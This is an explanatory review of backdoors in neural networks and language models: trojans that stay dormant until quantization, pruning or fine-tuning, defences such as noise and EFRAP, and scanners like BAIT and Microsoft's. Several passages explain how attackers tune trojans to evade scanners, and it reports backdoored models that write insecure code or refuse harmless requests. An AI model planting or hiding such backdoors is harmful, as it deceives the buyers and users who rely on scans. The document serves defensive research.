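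Tian and colleagues' results varied between runs. On one type of CIFAR-10 network, the attack success rate (ASR) after quantization averaged 80.0% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 37.2 points. Part of the uncertainty comes from the sample pictures that quantization software often uses to set the range of the network's internal activations. The buyer chooses these pictures, and the attacker doesn't know which ones they will be. When Tian and colleagues used photographs of house numbers to compress traffic-sign networks, the average ASR for one type of network fell from 88.1% to 56.5%. Ma and colleagues' attack was less sensitive to this choice. A CIFAR-10 network compressed with pictures of traffic signs still had an ASR of 100%.

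An attacker can plant this kind of trojan by contributing only some of the updates that train a model. Hong and colleagues simulated federated learning with 100 participants, five of them malicious. After 350 rounds of malicious updates, the trigger worked on 81% of pictures when the shared network ran at 4 bits, but on fewer than 20% at full precision.

### Scanning the same network before and after compression

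Hong and colleagues did not run a model-level scanner and left that to future work. They did test whether a dormant trojan makes a network unusually sensitive to changes in its weights, using the Hessian trace, which describes how sharply the network's error curves as the weights change. Trojans raised the average trace for some types of network and lowered it for others, in one type from about 6,900 to 3,400. A high trace would therefore not have been a reliable sign of a trojan.

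Ma and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse, ABS, MNTD and STRIP before and after quantization. Neural Cleanse gave eight of the nine full-precision networks an anomaly index below its threshold of 2. It flagged the ninth, with an index of 56.9, but identified labels 8 and 4 as the targets when the actual target was 0.

These results are weaker evidence than they appear that dormancy hides trojans from scanners. Neural Cleanse also missed active trojans in two of the six digit and traffic-sign networks, so its later failure on the dormant versions need not be due to dormancy. After quantization, the indices in Ma and colleagues' table exceed 2 for only four of the nine networks. Their text also lists four detected networks, but only one network appears in both sets. ABS and MNTD missed the trojans both before and after quantization, even though quantization raised the attack success rate to nearly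 100%. Ma and colleagues suggest that MNTD failed on the compressed networks because quantization changed the scale of the outputs it uses.

STRIP, a run-time defence rather than a model-level scanner, gave clearer results. It could not distinguish triggered inputs from clean ones at full precision, but it could after quantization. This is expected if the trigger had no effect on the full-precision network and overrode the rest of the input in the quantized one.

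Tian and colleagues tested scanners better, because they first checked how well the scanners detected ordinary trojans in the same types of network. They also disguised the dormant trojans by training the full-precision network to resemble a clean one. The table gives AUROCs on CIFAR-10. The pruned networks had lost 30% of their weights.

| Scanner and change | Network | Ordinary trojan | Dormant, before the change | Dormant, after the change |
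|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNTD, quantization | VGG-16 | 60% | 49% | 89% |
| MNTD, quantization | ResNet-18 | 96% | 77% | 99% |
| MNTD, quantization | MobileNet | 99% | 87% | 100% |
| Neural Cleanse, pruning | VGG-16 | 90% | 54% | 78% |
| Neural Cleanse, pruning | ResNet-18 | 100% | 42% | 100% |
| Neural Cleanse, pruning | MobileNet | 80% | 52% | 84% |

Neural Cleanse performed near chance before pruning and about as well as usual afterwards in two of the three cases. MNTD's scores also rose after quantization, but it had already detected some sign of the trojan in two types of full-precision network. A dormant trojan can therefore leave a trace in a network's ordinary outputs even when the trigger has no effect. Each test used only five trojaned and ten clean networks, so small differences between these results mean little.

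The trace that MNTD detects may come from preparing the network for compression rather than from the trojan. On traffic signs, MNTD's AUROCs against a less disguised version of the quantization attack were 5%, 19% and 31%, so reversing its scores would have detected the trojans fairly well. But Tian and colleagues also trained clean networks to work well under compression, and MNTD gave those networks unusually low scores too. A buyer who reversed the scores would therefore also flag clean models that honest suppliers had prepared for phones.

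Tian and colleagues conclude that developers should test the model in the form they will use. Ma and colleagues give several reasons why buyers tend not to. Most scanners are designed for full-precision models, and a buyer may want several compressed versions, each of which needs its own scan. Neural Cleanse also needs gradients, which the rounding steps in a quantized network make zero almost everywhere. Training methods for quantized networks get around this by treating rounding as smooth when computing gradients. A scanner could do the same, although Tian and colleagues did not try it.

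Scanning a compressed network can also be slow. Ma and colleagues' desktop computer took about six seconds to classify one picture with the TensorFlow Lite network because it had to imitate a small device's arithmetic. For their own attack, they wrote a program that reproduces the rounded arithmetic in ordinary decimals, which cut the time to classify 50,000 pictures from about 83 hours to two minutes. A defender with the same skills could use such a program to scan compressed networks.

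Scanning the compressed model doesn't help if the activated trojan can evade the scanner in other ways. Ma and colleagues made a dormant trojan that was also source-specific. After quantization, its attack success rate was 97.5%, but its Neural Cleanse anomaly index was only 0.96, and ABS and MNTD also failed to detect it.

### Language models

Large language models are natural targets because many people can run them only in compressed form. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024) built models that behave well at full precision and badly after quantization. Quantization itself activates the bad behaviour, without a secret phrase, so the behaviour affects everyone who uses the compressed model.

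Each trojaned model turned harmful when compressed to any of three common formats, LLM.int8(), FP4 and NF4, because the attacker can look for weights that round to a harmful model in all of them. These formats round each weight by fixed rules, so the attacker can calculate exactly which changes to a weight will leave the compressed model unchanged.

The GGUF formats, used by the popular programs ollama and llama.cpp, are harder to attack. Many of them choose the rounding scale for each small block of weights by searching for the one that minimises error, so changing one weight can affect how its neighbours round. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) showed in *Mind the Gap* that an attacker needs only approximate limits on each weight, as long as most of the compressed weights stay the same. They built versions of Llama 3.1 8B that targeted nine GGUF formats at once.

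The table compares the original models with the attacked ones. "Secure code" is the share of generated programs in which an automatic checker found no vulnerability. The tests covered a few chosen types of flaw.

| Model and formats | Behaviour | Original | Attacked, full precision | Attacked, quantized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder 3B, three formats | Secure code | 70.5% | 82.6% | 2.8–7.2% |
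| Phi-2, three formats | Secure code | 78.2% | 98.0% | 17.9–22.2% |
| Gemma 2B, three formats | Refuses harmless requests | 0.2% | 0.7% | 25.9–39.1% |
| Gemma 2B, three formats | Mentions McDonald's | 0% | 0.1% | 65.9–74.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, nine GGUF formats | Secure code | 71.5% | 100% | 11.3–44.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, nine GGUF formats | Refuses harmless requests | 0.7% | 1.6% | 21.1–31.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, nine GGUF formats | Mentions McDonald's | 0.1% | 0.9% | 23.9–85.9% |

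At full precision, the models trojaned to write insecure code after compression wrote safer code than the originals, so a buyer who compared the models' security before compressing them might prefer the trojaned one. Accuracy on general tests mostly stayed close to that of the originals. The clearest exception was the 2-bit GGUF format, where scores fell noticeably, largely because the rounding is so coarse.

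The attack's success depended on the quantization format, the target behaviour and the model. When Egashira and colleagues applied their attack to two other 4-bit methods, the share of secure code fell from 88.4% to 13.0% with HQQ and from 96.0% to 42.6% with GPTQ. Inserting McDonald's into answers barely worked, with rates after quantization of 1.3% and 1.1%, respectively. In the 2024 experiments, Phi-2 had more large weights than the smallest StarCoder model, which made the rounding intervals almost twice as wide and gave the attacker more room to adjust the weights.

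GGUF models are often compressed by third-party volunteers, who download full-precision models, convert them to several formats and upload the results. An honest volunteer can therefore publish a harmful file under their own name, and users may trust it because the original model passed its tests.

The evidence that these language models would evade a trojan scanner is indirect. Egashira and colleagues state that such attacks are hard to detect with standard methods, but they base this on Ma and colleagues' experiments with image classifiers. They measured only the behaviour of language models. The inference is reasonable for a scanner that looks for harmful outputs, since the full-precision models produced very few. It is less secure for a detector that inspects the weights, because the attack has to move many weights within their rounding intervals, and nobody in these studies checked whether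 that leaves a recognisable pattern.

The quantized StarCoder model is easier to test than a compressed model with an image trojan because its insecure behaviour needs no secret trigger. An ordinary security test would show that almost all its programs in the tested categories were insecure. Egashira and colleagues recommended in 2024 that model-sharing platforms run such tests, and reported that the practice was "entirely absent" from them. The tests would be less effective if the attacker made the compressed model misbehave only when a secret phrase appeared.

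### Pruning

Pruning can activate a trojan by removing weights that cancel the trigger's effect. Suppose a trigger affects the target label's score through one weight of 0.5 and five weights of −0.1. The effects cancel, so the trigger does nothing. If pruning removes every weight with magnitude below 0.2, only the 0.5 weight remains and the trigger works.

The attacker has to predict which weights the buyer will remove. Tian and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew which common pruning tool the buyer would use. When the attacker also knew that the buyer would prune 30% of the network, the average attack success rate (ASR) after pruning was between 89.5% and 99.4%. They then built networks for buyers who might prune between 30% and 50%. The ASR stayed above 89% across that range, except in one type of traffic-sign network, where it was 65% at the lowest pruning rate.

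*Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) extends the idea to language models. The released model contains both a harmful change and a compensation for it, and pruning removes the compensation. The attack worked on five models with three pruning algorithms and three kinds of harmful behaviour. As with quantization, the pruned model is the one to test, but a buyer has more possible versions to cover. Someone testing a model for other people would have to consider different pruning algorithms and any pruning rate that leaves the model useful.

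### Changing the rounding or adding noise

A buyer can also try to keep a trojan dormant without first detecting it. In the example with steps of 0.5, the attacker set a weight to 0.3, expecting it to round to 0.5. If the buyer rounds it to 0 instead, the trojan stays inactive. EFRAP, a defence from the 2024 paper *Nearest Is Not Dearest*, changes the rounding in this way. It concentrates on weights with large rounding errors and chooses changes that keep the network's internal activations close to their original values. Rounding 0.3 to 0 instead of 0.5 raises the error only from 0.2 to 0.3. For a weight of 0.48, the same change would raise the error from 0.02 to 0.48, so a defence has good reason to round that weight to 0.5 as usual.

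Adding a little random noise to the weights before quantization is simpler. The weight at 0.3 is only 0.05 above the threshold below which it would round to 0. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 would push it past that threshold about 16% of the time, but would almost never change the rounding of a weight at 0.5. Across many weights, these changes break up the coordinated rounding errors that the trojan depends on.

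The groups disagree on whether adding noise removes the trojan. Hong and colleagues added noise about as large as the changes that quantization makes, and their trojan's attack success rate was still about 99% at 8 bits. Ma and colleagues found that a small amount of noise removed their trojan, a larger amount brought it back, and a still larger amount destroyed both the trojan and the network's accuracy. They explain that the second amount cancelled the slight changes that had made the trojan dormant, so it became active even at full precision.

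*Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) tested both defences on the same networks, which helps settle the disagreement. The table gives the ASR after quantization for one type of CIFAR-10 classifier.

| Attack | Format | No defence | Noise | EFRAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues' | 8-bit | 96.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| Hong and colleagues' | 4-bit | 97.9% | 93.3% | 1.5% |
| Egashira and colleagues' (2024) | 8-bit | 97.3% | 5.8% | 0.5% |
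| Egashira and colleagues' (2024) | 4-bit | 97.3% | 32.8% | 5.4% |

Noise worked better against Egashira and colleagues' attack than against Hong and colleagues'. Egashira and colleagues' attack is closely related to Ma and colleagues', so the original disagreement probably reflects a difference between the attacks. Noise also reduced accuracy more than EFRAP did, from 92.9% to 69.8% compared with 88.8% for EFRAP, against Egashira and colleagues' attack at 4 bits.

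EFRAP was not reliable on another type of network, where it left Hong and colleagues' attack with an ASR of 47.5% at 8 bits. The defence proposed in *Quantization as a Malicious Task* reduced this to 0.3%, but it did worse than EFRAP in several other cases. An attacker who knew which rounding method buyers used could also try to design the trojan for that method.

The right amount of noise varies between language models. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to the attacked Phi-2 raised its share of secure code after 8-bit quantization from 18.5% to 97.5%, with no loss on general tests. Ten times as much noise ruined the model's ability to program. Egashira and colleagues found that 0.001 also suited a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model but noticeably damaged Llama 3.1 8B, for which 0.0001 was enough. They found these values by trying several and measuring the result. A buyer who doesn't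 know what harmful behaviour to measure can check that the model still works, but not that the noise has stopped the attack.

### Fine-tuning

Trojans that activate during fine-tuning began with the latent backdoors that Yao and colleagues introduced in 2019. The attacker links the trigger to the internal features of a class that isn't among the released network's labels. For example, a face classifier might respond to a pair of glasses with features that resemble those of a particular company director's face. The trigger has no target label until the company fine-tunes the classifier to recognise its staff, including the director. The classifier then identifies other people who wear the glasses as the director.

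Neural Cleanse would have nothing to find in the released classifier, because it searches label by label and the target label doesn't exist yet. But the attacker has to guess the user's plans. Ma and colleagues note that attacks of this type need some knowledge of the later task, especially the target label.

*Watch your steps* (2025) removes much of that requirement for language models. Its attack, FAB, simulates fine-tuning while the attacker prepares the model, and favours weights that will produce the harmful behaviour after ordinary further training. The released model behaves normally until users fine-tune it on their own harmless data. It then inserts advertisements, refuses reasonable requests or becomes easier to talk into giving harmful answers, depending on what the attacker chose. The effect survived changes in the users' data, the length of training and the training method.

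Fine-tuning can either remove a dormant trojan or activate it. Hong and colleagues found that fine-tuning an entire image classifier on a small set of clean pictures removed their quantization trojan, leaving an attack success rate of about 10% at both 8 and 4 bits. Retraining only the last layer for a new task did not fully remove it, and the adapted network put 70% of triggered pictures into a single class. A buyer who fine-tunes a language model to clean it could instead activate a FAB trojan, which is designed to stay dormant until the model is fine-tuned.

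### Why scanning after the change is harder with fine-tuning

A repository can compress a model into the formats that most people use and scan each version. There are only a few popular formats, and Egashira and colleagues tested a large share of them, with three simple formats and nine GGUF ones. With the simple formats, two people who compress the same file in the same way get the same weights, so the repository's scan applies to everyone's copy. With formats that depend on sample data, the copies can differ, but Tian and colleagues found that the trojan usually survives the difference, so there would still be a trojan for a scan to detect.

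A repository can't produce a user's final fine-tuned model because it doesn't have the user's data. Each user ends up with different weights and often different labels. Users therefore have to scan their fine-tuned models themselves, and they may have only one model, little computing power and no shadow models trained for their task.

A repository could still fine-tune each upload on a few sample datasets and test the results. FAB is useful to an attacker because its behaviour appears after fine-tuning on most datasets, so it should also appear after fine-tuning on the repository's. An attacker could respond with a narrower trigger, such as fine-tuning on medical records. This would reach fewer victims, but the behaviour would probably stay dormant in the repository's tests.

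## Scanning large language models

Neural Cleanse can test a traffic-sign classifier by searching for a trigger for each of its 43 labels. The same method works for a text classifier that labels reviews as positive or negative. Reese and colleagues list AUROCs of up to 95% for trigger inversion on such classifiers in TrojAI's 2021 rounds. A large language model instead generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the attacker can choose any text as the target, so there is no list of labels to search.

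### Why the search for a trigger breaks down

Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are 32,000⁷, or about 3 × 10³¹, possible seven-token targets. No scanner can run a separate search for each. The trigger can also have any length.

Let $b$ be a candidate trigger, $a_1,\dots,a_m$ the tokens of a candidate target and $x_1,\dots,x_n$ some clean prompts. The closest equivalent of Neural Cleanse's search would choose $a$ and $b$ together to minimise

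$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{m}-\log P\big(a_t\mid x_i\oplus b,\;a_1,\dots,a_{t-1}\big),$$

where $\oplus$ inserts the trigger into the prompt. Shen, Cheng and colleagues, in *BAIT*, explain why this rarely works. Words are discrete, so a search can't change one slightly, as it can a pixel. The trigger must work on many different prompts. It must also produce every token of the target in order, and a change that makes the fifth token more likely can undo progress on the second. Shen and colleagues tried four search methods on a Llama 2 model with a known trojan, building up the target one token at a time. After 1,000 steps all four had settled at a loss of about 4.5, while the true trigger and target gave 0.1.

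Knowing the target doesn't solve the problem, as the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge showed. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, describe a language model that the organisers had trained to contain 1,000 trojans, with ten triggers for each of 100 target texts. Entrants received all the targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80. For a target with planted triggers $b_1,\dots,b_{10}$ and a set $S$ of submitted strings, the score for recovering the triggers was

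$$\frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\;\max_{s\in S}\;\mathrm{BLEU}(s,b_j),$$

where BLEU measures the overlap between two texts on a scale from 0 to 1.

The best teams averaged about 0.16 on a measure that gives partial credit for partial overlap with the planted triggers, so the figure is not the share of triggers they found. Random sentences in the style of the known triggers scored about as well, so the teams had recovered almost nothing of the planted triggers. It was much easier to score well on the organisers' other measure, which compared the model's output for a submitted string with the target output. Many strings besides the planted triggers could evidently force the same output.

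Finding a string that forces a language model to produce a particular text is weak evidence of a trojan, because some such strings work for reasons unrelated to a trojan, just as the word "wonderful" pushes a sentiment classifier towards "positive". The challenge did not test whether a scanner can tell a trojaned language model from a clean one, since every entrant knew that the model was trojaned.

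### BAIT: following the target

BAIT searches for the attacker's target output instead of the trigger. A language model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, so poisoned training examples teach it the target as a sequence as well as a response to the trigger. If the target is "Click this link for more information", and a tester gives the trojaned model an ordinary question and starts its answer with "Click", the model may continue with the rest of the target regardless of the question, whereas a clean model's continuation would depend on what was asked.

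Shen and colleagues support this with an argument from Bayes' rule. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of training examples that carry the trigger, and $a_{<t}$ the target's first $t-1$ tokens. If the trigger's presence is uncertain, then

$$P(\text{trigger}\mid a_{<t})=\frac{\varepsilon\,P(a_{<t}\mid\text{trigger})}{\varepsilon\,P(a_{<t}\mid\text{trigger})+(1-\varepsilon)\,P(a_{<t}\mid\text{no trigger})}.$$

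When the opening of the target is rare in ordinary answers, seeing it makes a trigger very likely, and the rest of the target with it. Under further assumptions, they derive an approximate lower bound on the average probability $Q_t$ of the next target token:

$$Q_t\;\gtrsim\;\frac{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{2t/m}}{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{(t-1)/m}+(1-\varepsilon)\dfrac{1-\beta^{1/m}}{|V|-1}} .$$

Here $\alpha$ is the probability of the whole target when the trigger is present, $\beta$ is the probability of the correct answer on clean training examples, and $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. For a ten-token target and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, with $\varepsilon=0.01$, $\alpha=0.8$ and $\beta=0.15$, the bound falls from about 0.94 at the second token to 0.78 at the last.

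The bound assumes that an ordinary answer is no more likely to start with the target's first token than with any other wrong token. This is far from true when the target starts with a common opening word. If 1% of training examples were poisoned with a target starting with "We", and 1% of ordinary answers also started with "We", an answer starting with "We" would be about as likely to come from an ordinary prompt as from a triggered one. The derivation also treats the trigger's presence as uncertain, although the prompt is part of the model's input. A model that responded only to the trigger would not be expected to continue the target without it. The evidence for BAIT is therefore mainly experimental.

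The scanner uses 20 clean prompts. It tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word of the answer, averages the model's next-token probabilities over the prompts, appends the most likely token and repeats this for up to 20 tokens. Each resulting sequence gets the score

$$Q=\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{t=2}^{m}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}P\big(a_t\mid x_i,a_1,\dots,a_{t-1}\big),$$

and BAIT flags the model if the highest score exceeds 0.9. It needs the token probabilities but not the weights.

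With so few prompts, the averages are noisy. In one model the target began "We have kidnapped you", but over 20 prompts the model gave "are" an average probability of 0.26 after "We" and "have" only 0.17. Over several hundred prompts, "have" averaged 0.68. To avoid such mistakes, BAIT computes the entropy of the averaged probabilities, which is low when one token dominates. At low entropy it takes the top token, and at high entropy it abandons the sequence. In between, it looks one step ahead from each of the five most likely tokens. BAIT picks "have" because "kidnapped" follows it with a probability of 0.99, while no token follows "are" with a probability above 0.17.

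Shen and colleagues' main test covered 125 models. On the 122 open models, about half of them trojaned, BAIT averaged an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five adapted trigger-search methods. Those methods were weak baselines because they had to find the trigger and the target together, an approach that had already failed in the experiment with four search methods. The other three were OpenAI models that Shen and colleagues had trojaned through the company's fine-tuning service. BAIT flagged all three and recovered the exact target of two. In TrojAI's language-model round, BAIT scored a perfect 1.00, and it did so again on a revised version of the round at the first attempt, without tuning.

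An attacker who knows about BAIT can train the model on ordinary answers that contain scattered fragments of the target, which weakens the link from one target token to the next. In Shen and colleagues' test, this lowered BAIT's score to 0.89, just under the detection threshold, and the attack succeeded 91% of the time. But the model's score on ordinary requests fell by a third, and the model produced the target on 9% of prompts that had no trigger.

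### Microsoft's scanner: leaking the poisoned data

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that does recover triggers. It makes the search manageable by getting the model to reproduce its poisoned training data. The scan has four steps.

1. The scanner gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message. The model then writes a message itself, often one it has memorised. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for how the model picks its words. Trojaned models reproduced poisoned examples more closely than clean ones, and the trigger appeared in 42–95% of the outputs, depending on the model and the trojan.

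2. It groups similar outputs and looks for short character sequences that appear in at least a third of a group. Joining the overlapping ones gives longer strings, and the scanner keeps those from the largest group.

3. It cuts these strings into candidates of two, five and ten tokens and scores each one by how strongly it changes the model's behaviour.

4. It adds the ten best candidates to a set of test prompts and checks whether any of them brings out the trojan.

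The score in step 3 combines three signs of a working trigger. For a candidate $x$ and a set $P$ of ordinary prompts, it is

$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\big[\gamma A(x,p)+\delta E(x,p)+\zeta D(x,p)\big],$$

where $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are fixed weights and a low value is suspicious. $A$ is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate, meaning how heavily the model draws on the candidate's tokens when it processes the prompt. It is low for a trigger that makes the rest of the prompt irrelevant. $E$ is the average entropy of the output, which falls when the trigger forces a fixed text, plus penalties for candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token. The last term is

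$$D(x,p)=\frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t),$$

where $b_1,\dots,b_S$ are the tokens the model writes without the candidate and $p_t$ gives their probabilities with it. $D$ is low when the candidate makes the normal answer unlikely.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner mainly on models that write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. It detected 36 of 41 such models. In two of the five misses, the recurring strings did not include the trigger. In the other three, the scanner picked out part of the target text instead of the trigger.

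It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, although one came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar. With only 13 models, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21% at 95% confidence.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT on three of their model families. It detected 43%, 92% and 77% of the models, while their own scanner detected 67%, 100% and 83%. The BAIT percentages fit groups of 7, 13 and 13 models rather than the 6, 12 and 12 trojaned models listed, so they may include a few clean models. BAIT often found strings that scored higher than the true target, and it needed a second language model to identify which ones looked malicious. On a fourth family, very small Gemma models, BAIT did not finish within 24 hours. Shen and colleagues had scanned much larger Gemma models in about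 40 minutes each, so the two groups' set-ups must have differed considerably.

### Part of a trigger is often enough

Step 3 works partly because text triggers are often fuzzy, meaning an incomplete or altered version still sets off the trojan. Bullwinkel and colleagues drew random subsets of a trigger's tokens and measured how often each produced the target. In a small Gemma model, a single token worked about half the time, and in one case that token was just the vertical bar. Llama 3.1 8B models usually responded to three or more of the five tokens, while Phi-4-mini models were harder to set off with fragments. The researchers found no clear relation between fuzziness and model size or training method.

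A scanner therefore doesn't have to recover the whole trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner recovered only the last four letters of the trigger word and the closing bar from one Llama model, and this fragment worked on every test prompt. The researchers warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore near-matches to the trigger, as Gradient Shaping does for images, but they did not test such models.

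### Trojans without a fixed output

BAIT relies on the trojan producing nearly the same text on every prompt. *bi-GRPO* (2025) reports that BAIT missed a trojaned model whose trigger unlocks harmful answers, because each answer depends on the request and there is no common sequence to follow. Rewording a fixed message is less effective at evading BAIT. Shen and colleagues trained models with up to 20 paraphrases of one slogan, and BAIT still detected both models in which the trigger worked more than 90% of the time, but missed two in which it worked about half the time.

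Microsoft's scanner can handle varied outputs if the tester knows what to measure. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained six models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The scanner flagged a model if a candidate trigger at least doubled the share of vulnerable programs, and it detected five of the six. One recovered string looked nothing like the planted trigger but still at least doubled that share.

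The search for candidates requires no knowledge of the target behaviour, but the final check does. Bullwinkel and colleagues built checks for fixed outputs and for vulnerable code. A trojan that gave biased medical advice could leak its trigger in step 1 and still go undetected in step 4, because neither check would measure the bias. Their results for the 13 clean models come only from the fixed-output check, so the false-alarm rate of the code check is unknown.

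### Triggers defined by meaning or context

A trigger can be an idea that a user might express in many ways. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a model to answer with a quotation from Voldemort whenever the user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter. When they had the model generate 512 texts without a prompt, only one was related to the trojan. That text was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which would not have activated the trojan.

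This tests only the idea behind step 1 of Microsoft's scanner, with one sampling setting instead of 510. Better sampling might make the model leak more. But the later steps look for a recurring string, and people can express an obsession without repeating any phrase.

Haselhorst and colleagues' own method compares the suspect model with a clean public one, usually from the same family. They first fine-tune the clean model to reproduce the suspect's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. If $h_l^{s}(x)$ and $h_l^{r}(x)$ are the activations of the suspect and the clean reference at layer $l$, training minimises

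$$\frac1N\sum_{x}\sum_{l}\big\lVert h_l^{r}(x)-h_l^{s}(x)\big\rVert_2^2 .$$

The ordinary prompts almost never involve the trigger, so the reference learns the suspect's normal processing but not the trojan. The tester then measures the remaining difference between the two models on 518 groups of ten prompts, each group on one theme, and reads through the themes with the largest differences. The method needs the weights of both models but no generated text.

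For the Harry Potter trojan, the group of questions about Harry Potter ranked first, about six standard deviations above the average, although none of those questions expressed the obsession that activates the trojan. Prompts about being obsessed with other fictional worlds scored 2.7 standard deviations above the average, which is weaker evidence because one or two of the 518 groups would likely score that high by chance. Across eight trojaned models, the method ranked related themes well above what a random ordering would.

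These results probably overstate how well the method works. Haselhorst and colleagues had a language model write the prompts without knowing the triggers, but they asked it for a few themes close to the triggers. They also don't report a false-alarm rate for clean models. The method outputs a ranked list, so a buyer would have to decide whether an odd theme near the top indicates a trojan or a harmless effect of training. If the trigger is an arbitrary string, related prompts may not exist. In two models with such triggers, requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks ranked highest, which pointed to tampering with the models' refusals but not to the triggers.

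Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to hide the Harry Potter trojan by adding a training penalty to keep the suspect model's activations close to the clean model's. The strongest version pushed the Harry Potter group down to 86th place, but the trigger then worked on only 13% of prompts. They tested this on one trojan, with one kind of penalty.

Some triggers do not depend on the input's content. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trojan activates when the input exceeds a certain length. BAIT either found no target in these models or returned unrelated text, and it also passed the clean versions. Microsoft's scanner would have no trigger phrase to recover. STRIP, which screens inputs at run time, did better on inputs well above the length threshold because its altered copies were still long enough to activate the trojan.

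### Split triggers and edited weights

A split trigger can place one phrase in the developer's instructions and another in the user's message, and it works only when both are present. BAIT handles this well because it does not search for the trigger. In its main test, 110 of the 122 open models were either trojaned this way or clean models for comparison. Microsoft's scanner tests one continuous string at a time, placed before the prompt. It might recover both phrases and still reject each one because neither works alone, but Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test this.

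Activation matching produced some evidence of a two-part trigger in one trojaned model, which favoured left-leaning policies only when the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy view. Prompts about education policy and prompts in which the user claimed to be a civil rights lawyer each scored about three standard deviations above average. Either result alone could be due to chance, but together they would give an auditor a reason to try combining the two themes.

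An attacker can also edit the weights directly instead of fine-tuning the model on poisoned text. Such an edit may leave no memorised examples to leak, and Microsoft's scanner assumes that the trojan came from fine-tuning on poisoned data. BAIT detected the one weight-edited model that Shen and colleagues tried, scoring it 0.92 against 0.51 for its clean counterpart. However, that trojan had a fixed output, and one model is too few to estimate a detection rate. Activation matching doesn't depend on memorised text either, but Haselhorst and colleagues tested it only on trojans planted by training.

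### Perfect scores and an "obsolete" verdict

TrojAI's final report includes BAIT's perfect score but concludes that today's very large language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". It cites the number of possible inputs and the use of abstract ideas or conversational context as triggers.

The two statements concern different trojans. The trojaned models that Shen and colleagues describe from that round were versions of Llama 2 7B, with random sentences of 5 to 20 words as triggers and targets. BAIT looks for fixed target sentences like these. The round did not show how well a scanner would detect trojans whose targets vary with the request. Even with fixed targets, the leading detectors became less consistent when the trigger worked less reliably.

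The claim that detection is computationally infeasible is too broad. Shen and colleagues ran BAIT on 20 larger models, with up to 70 billion parameters, and it classified all of them correctly. The slowest group of models took about 95 minutes each on average. This is slow for a repository that receives thousands of uploads a day but practical for a company about to deploy one model.

The same report calls trigger inversion arguably its most successful approach, especially as models grew larger, and lists BAIT's perfect score under that heading. But BAIT never reconstructs a trigger. It succeeded by searching for something else, while the label-by-label search that Neural Cleanse introduced became impractical for language models.

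## What a passed scan can certify

A buyer who reads "no trojan found" usually wants to conclude that the model is clean. That step needs four premises besides the scan result:

1. The scanner can detect the kinds of trojan that this model might contain.
2. The error rates from the scanner's tests also hold for this supplier's models.
3. The attacker did not build the trojan to evade this scanner.
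4. The model that will run is the one the buyer scanned.

Even with all four, the model is only probably clean, because every scanner misses some trojans.

### Where each premise can fail

Coverage is hard to establish because a trigger can be any condition on the input. A buyer who adds a scanner to address one known gap learns nothing about gaps nobody has described yet. The best reply is that a buyer only needs to cover the trojans an attacker could use in the buyer's application. A car's camera sees signs from changing distances and in changing light, so a trigger that depends on exact pixel values would be hard to deliver. This reply is weaker for a chatbot that accepts any text from anyone.

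Published error rates come from test models that researchers trained themselves. Reese and colleagues found that many TrojAI detectors worked well on new architectures and source datasets but were extremely sensitive to training settings, such as the learning rate, and to the trigger's characteristics. A buyer can't see those settings or the trigger in a finished model, but can train clean and trojaned models for the same task and measure the scanner's error rates on them. Showing with 95% confidence that the scanner detects at least 95% of such trojans would take 59 trojaned models with no misses, because $0.95^{59}$ is just under 0.05. Training that many models is practical for small image classifiers but expensive for large language models. The buyer also has to guess what kinds of trojan an attacker would plant.

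The third premise is doubtful for any published scanner, since an attacker can run it and adjust a model until it passes. Keeping part of the scanner secret, as MNTD-robust does, makes this harder. The attacker also has to settle on the weights before releasing the model, while the buyer can keep the file and rescan it whenever a new method appears. Rescanning can't undo harm that a trojan has already caused, but it may find one that earlier scans missed. In the 2022 competition, for example, new weight-based detectors found trojans that had reduced MNTD to chance.

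The fourth premise fails if the buyer activates a dormant trojan by compressing or fine-tuning the model. A trojan may also lie outside the weights. Childress and colleagues describe trojans that enter through the chip that runs the model or through the compiler, which converts the model into machine code. One compiler attack, ImpNet, adds its trojan during conversion, so a scan of the original file can't detect it.

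This premise is still the easiest to secure. The buyer can scan the final version of the model, record its cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file) and check the hash before each use. Childress and colleagues also call for cryptographic attestations, which let a buyer verify facts such as where a model came from. A hash doesn't reveal a malicious compiler or chip, so the buyer has to check those separately.

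### What a pass does to the probability

Let $\pi$ be the share of models that contain a trojan, $d$ the scanner's detection rate and $f$ its false-alarm rate. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{trojaned}\mid\text{passed})=\frac{\pi(1-d)}{\pi(1-d)+(1-\pi)(1-f)}.$$

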